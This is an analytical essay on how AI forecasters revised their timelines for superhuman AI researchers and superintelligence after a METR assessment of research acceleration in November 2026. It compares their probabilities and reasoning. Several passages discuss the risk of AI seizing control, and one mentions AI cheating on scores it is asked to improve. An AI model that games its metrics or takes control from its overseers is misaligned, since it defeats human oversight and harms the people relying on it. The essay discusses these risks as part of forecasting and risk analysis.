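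When Jaffe and Sherburn add their trend in experimental taste, the self-improvement loop sustains itself in most of the cases that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself in far fewer cases, and in none once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A company could therefore automate most of its research without the loop sustaining itself, because it would still have to pay for chips and for the people who decide how to use them.

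## November 2026: who changed their forecasts and who did not

In November nobody could show whether the acceleration would compound, but forecasters still made numerical predictions for the next few years. Within a week of METR's assessment, some had brought their dates forward by years. Others hardly changed theirs, or changed them and then reconsidered. They were often forecasting different events, so different numbers don't always mean that they disagreed.

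### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, gave the fullest account of how their forecast changed. On 10 November, they wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately and substantially slowed down.

In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland started from a later forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues recorded Lifland's April median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, as mid-2030, and the group's August update moved its dates only slightly earlier.

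The group now also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. Such AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for the change. By their calculation, AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

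| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's work at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

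The third row uses Anthropic's September figures. Neither its method nor the straight-line projection for research taste includes any further speed-up from automation, so the group arrived at 2027 from the faster pace alone, without assuming compounding.

The exact pace may not matter much. METR estimated 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. If the recent pace was lower than the group assumed by that ratio, and nothing else changed, the eight months to July 2027 would become about eleven, moving the date only to October. The forecast depends much more on how close AI already is to a top researcher's taste. TasteVal measured only the part of taste that goes into designing experiments, and nobody has a good measure of the rest.

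The February date comes from the group's full model, which it runs many times with different assumptions, each run producing one possible future. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The group kept the model but threw out the runs that did not match METR's figure, then looked at what happened next in the rest. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste had already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up then grew more slowly than in a typical run that only had to match November.

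An observation in the last 4% of a forecast can mean that the world took an unlikely path or that the model is wrong. Filtering the runs assumes the first explanation. Lifland and colleagues also looked for a mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusions. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors, though they doubted that these would overturn the result. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the group's overall judgment that 2027 is more likely than not.

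### A surprise for Greenblatt but not for Mowshowitz

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's implied factor is 1.7, a gain of 70%, which is more than twice the top of his range. He pointed out that *AI 2027* reaches the current level of speed-up around March 2027. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) quotes this comparison.

He was surprised by how much AI was speeding up research, but he had not underestimated the models' programming. Earlier in the year he had written for Redwood Research that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing some software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas.

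Greenblatt's forecast may still be right. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, which is inside his range.

Jurkovic based a forecast on Greenblatt's comparison. His median for superintelligence, if nobody intervenes to slow development, is perhaps early 2028, and he thinks METR's assessment is substantial evidence that it is less than two years away, even after allowing for doubts about the assessment's reliability. The comparison with *AI 2027* gives this forecast only limited support, because the scenario gets from March 2027 to superintelligence in under a year by assuming a fast takeoff. If each doubling of the pace of progress is harder than the last, real progress could be ahead of the scenario in November 2026 and fall behind it within months.

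Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave a different reason for making only minor updates to his forecast. He wrote on 9 November that he had already made the major ones. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought 2027 a little less likely than the AI Futures Project did, although he had been alarmed for longer. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

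He was also impatient with people who had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. But Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was still less than twofold.

### Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano's forecasts are the easiest to misquote, because he gave several for different events within about a week. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

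In one of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano rated the danger that AI would seize control in the next three years as high, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In a podcast interview on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the danger of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought the risk was significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down significantly.

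He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, if development continued on its current course and nobody slowed it. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

Constantin's headline gives the first of the podcast figures as "about 10%", which is firmer than what Christiano said. He was choosing between two orders of magnitude, 1% and 10%, and on that scale a risk of 4% is also nearer to 10%. The one-third is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of a takeover. If, for example, superintelligence led to a takeover within the year in half of cases, the risk at full speed would be about 17%, which fits Christiano's "significantly more". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises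 Christiano's view as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if the companies press ahead as fast as they can. That figure has no one-year limit, so it does not contradict the others.

Christiano said he had previously seen the risk as hypothetical, at some point in the future, and now saw it as severe within 6 to 12 months. Constantin reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

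His estimate of the danger also depends on computer security, separately from the pace of research. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems, with enough access to copy most of their algorithmic work. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival state could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks might take 6 to 12 months. Someone who accepts his one-third estimate for superintelligence could still give a lower or higher risk of takeover, depending on how much they trust the companies' defences.

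### Patel's move to 2030

The interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had just changed his own forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly come in 2027.

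Patel used the Automation Index more directly than the other forecasters here. He cited the 26%, together with METR's assessment and OpenAI's figures on the use of agents, as evidence that AI was already speeding up progress dramatically. The index does not measure speed, so it cannot support that claim by itself, though METR's estimate can if it is right. Patel gave more space to mathematics, where AI went from failing school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, and he expected AI research to follow the same course.

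Patel replied to readers on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Cindy Wu had argued that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that it cannot cheat, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel answered that AI research has many such scores. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is what pretraining improves. Researchers could also test how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

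The answer is convincing for pretraining but less so for reinforcement learning, which that score does not measure. Patel's other tests would be good ways to recognise a very capable AI, but a laboratory also needs measures it can use each day to see which of many small changes helped. In METR's November tests, the models failed to design useful evaluations, a skill close to the one Wu had in mind.

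Patel also said he does not think current AI is close to replacing most workers. He called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. His forecast depends on AI becoming good at AI research. He expects it to then make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects this general progress to bring the missing abilities.

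### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that last step. He discussed it with Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). According to Patel, Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance higher than 50%. Erdil himself gave a slightly more cautious estimate of 10–20% over the next three years, which runs to late 2029.

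They disagree about how far the software feedback loop would go. Erdil describes a strong version in which the loop continues through many orders of magnitude with no new chips and little new data except what AI generates, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, though he doesn't call it impossible.

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and AI's current weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear relatively quickly.

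METR's assessment bears much more on Kokotajlo's first claim than on his second. METR found that research had sped up while people were still directing it and the company was still adding computing power. Erdil could accept every number in the assessment and still doubt that a self-improvement loop would run for long on a fixed supply of chips. Before November, he already doubted that such a loop would make software much more than ten times as efficient.

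Patel also gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040. Patel's summary does not define the term, but if it includes physical work, full automation is much harder to achieve than automating AI research. It would be wrong to treat Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 as dates for the same event.

Erdil is not sceptical about AI in general. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even their lower figure is high enough that society needs a serious plan. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a few years unless the companies slow down substantially.

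### Others who moved less

Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings in his explanation of the assessment, but he became less comfortable with that position. On 22 November he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were updating too quickly.

He objects most to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Project's model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research, so evidence of faster research brings both dates forward. People with longer timelines usually dispute this step because they think AI will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. An AI might design excellent training methods and still lack the records of patients, factories or negotiations it would need to outdo the people who work in those areas. METR studied only AI research, so its assessment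 gives these people no reason to change their minds about the step. This is a good point against anyone who cites METR as support for superintelligence in 2027, but it doesn't affect the forecast for AI research.

Tadepalli also thinks the claimed gains per researcher are too large. His earlier explanation used a sevenfold speed-up of labour, which is equivalent to having about 11 times the computing power in Redwood Research's formula. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments, or firing 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree to either.

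OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply AI made labour only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. He expects the true figure to be higher, but not much higher.

The survey is better evidence than Anthropic's emoji polls because its question, similar to one Greenblatt recommended in April, involves a concrete sacrifice. But the answers compare new AI with older AI, so they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 itself contributed. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. The answers are stronger evidence against a sevenfold gain since late 2025 than against METR's much smaller estimate for overall progress.

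Tadepalli's other main argument concerns DeepMind. If better internal models kept a laboratory ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks and closed much of the gap in released models. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased ones. Its recovery is stronger evidence against an insurmountable lead than against a general speed-up, because a laboratory can catch up by spending more or learning from others while AI helps all of them.

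He is also suspicious of how asymmetric people's updates were. Any forecaster who changes their forecast a lot because of METR's assessment should be willing to reverse some of that change in response to evidence like DeepMind's recovery.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, whose earlier work estimated the strength of the software feedback loop, took a position between the two camps. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the date of full automation from what happens afterwards. Davidson updated strongly towards an earlier date, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

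Davidson reached this view by looking at each link in the loop. He now thinks more capable AI supplies much more research labour than he had thought, but he changed his view only slightly on whether extra labour can replace computing power. Anthropic's doubling is evidence against the extreme view that labour hardly helps unless the growth of computing power speeds up too. It does not test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Some methods may also work only in very large models, in which case researchers could not discover them without larger training runs.

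The last link is how much progress a given research effort yields. Davidson argues that if AI did not cause the faster progress, then either the same human effort is producing more progress than before, or some other input grew faster, such as hiring or computing power for experiments. The first possibility would also strengthen the loop once AI takes over the research. Tadepalli favours the second, since he thinks Anthropic probably increased its computing power for experiments faster than before, though outsiders cannot check whether it did. Davidson concluded that the question "could still go either way", and he felt less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

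Some people gave intermediate estimates with less argument. On 29 November, Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and thought it would probably arrive within three years. He added that its failure to arrive by then would not discredit people who had taken the possibility seriously.

Other sceptics had spoken before METR did. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI research, published *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) two days after Anthropic's index. He argued that the competitive culture of the San Francisco laboratories amplifies any concern about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 had not arrived when predicted. He accepted that thousands of agents were working fairly productively inside the companies, but said that the step from there to human extinction "feels very religious".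 His argument is a reason to give less weight to the staff's mood, including their answers to polls, but it has less force against METR's benchmark analysis. Ramez Naam, who later criticised Anthropic for withholding data, had also argued the sceptical case in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026).

### Why the same evidence moved people differently

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 | Event | Main evidence cited |
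|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% before 2029 | More likely than not in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI Researcher | METR; the September index in one method |
| Greenblatt | A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | *AI 2027* reaches the current level in about March 2027 | AI's effect on the pace of progress | METR |
| Mowshowitz | Had already moved | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | The companies' own statements; METR for minor changes |
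| Christiano | A hypothetical future risk | About one third within a year, without a slowdown | Superintelligence | METR; results in mathematics |
| Patel | At least most of a decade away | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | METR; OpenAI; the September index; mathematics |
| Erdil | Doubted a gain much above tenfold | 10–20% within three years | A long-running software feedback loop | Finds the evidence insufficient |
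| Davidson | Median estimate only just strong enough to accelerate | Could go either way | Acceleration after full automation | METR |
| Tadepalli | Largely endorsed METR's findings | Not likely in 2027 | Superintelligence | METR's limits; OpenAI's survey; DeepMind |

Forecasts differ partly because people started from different probabilities. Suppose METR's finding had an 80% chance of turning up if a Superhuman AI Researcher were coming in 2027, and a 20% chance if not. Someone who had given that event a 20% chance should move to 50%, while someone who had given it 5% should move only to about 17%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but one now sounds alarmed and the other sceptical. Mowshowitz's small change is also consistent with this, since he had already counted much of the evidence when the companies first described it.

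Some events in the table are also harder to reach than others. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the arrival of some capability, the point at which people can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover and human extinction. Extinction could come years after the capability arrives, or it might never happen.

The forecasts differ less when they are about nearly the same event. Valentine gives around a 20% chance that AI will outdo human experts at almost everything by about the end of 2027, Christiano gives about a third, and the AI Futures Project gives 35–65%. These differences are still large, but much smaller than the gap between 2027 and 2040. Some of the remaining difference comes from the conditions attached to the forecasts. Christiano's one third and the AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on nobody slowing down, while Christiano's figure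 of nearer 10% for takeover allows for a slowdown.

Trust also matters because Anthropic chose what the public could see. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. Readers can accept those conclusions if they trust METR's judgment, but the main evidence they can check for themselves is the benchmark index.

invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing acceleration. This pseudonymous writer still concluded that a crude form of self-improvement was already happening. In the example above, suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that such pressures would have produced the same finding whatever the truth. The finding is then only 1.5 times as likely if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming as if it is not,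 instead of four times, and a reader who started at 20% should move to about 27% instead of 50%.

The forecasts were not independent. Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling behind her claim about superintelligence within a year, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on his essay. On 17 November the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview had pushed him further towards expecting transformative change within months instead of years. Valentine mentions Christiano's estimate beside his own. Tadepalli disagrees with the others but uses Greenblatt's formula, so if its weights for labour and computing power are wrong, the error affects both sides.
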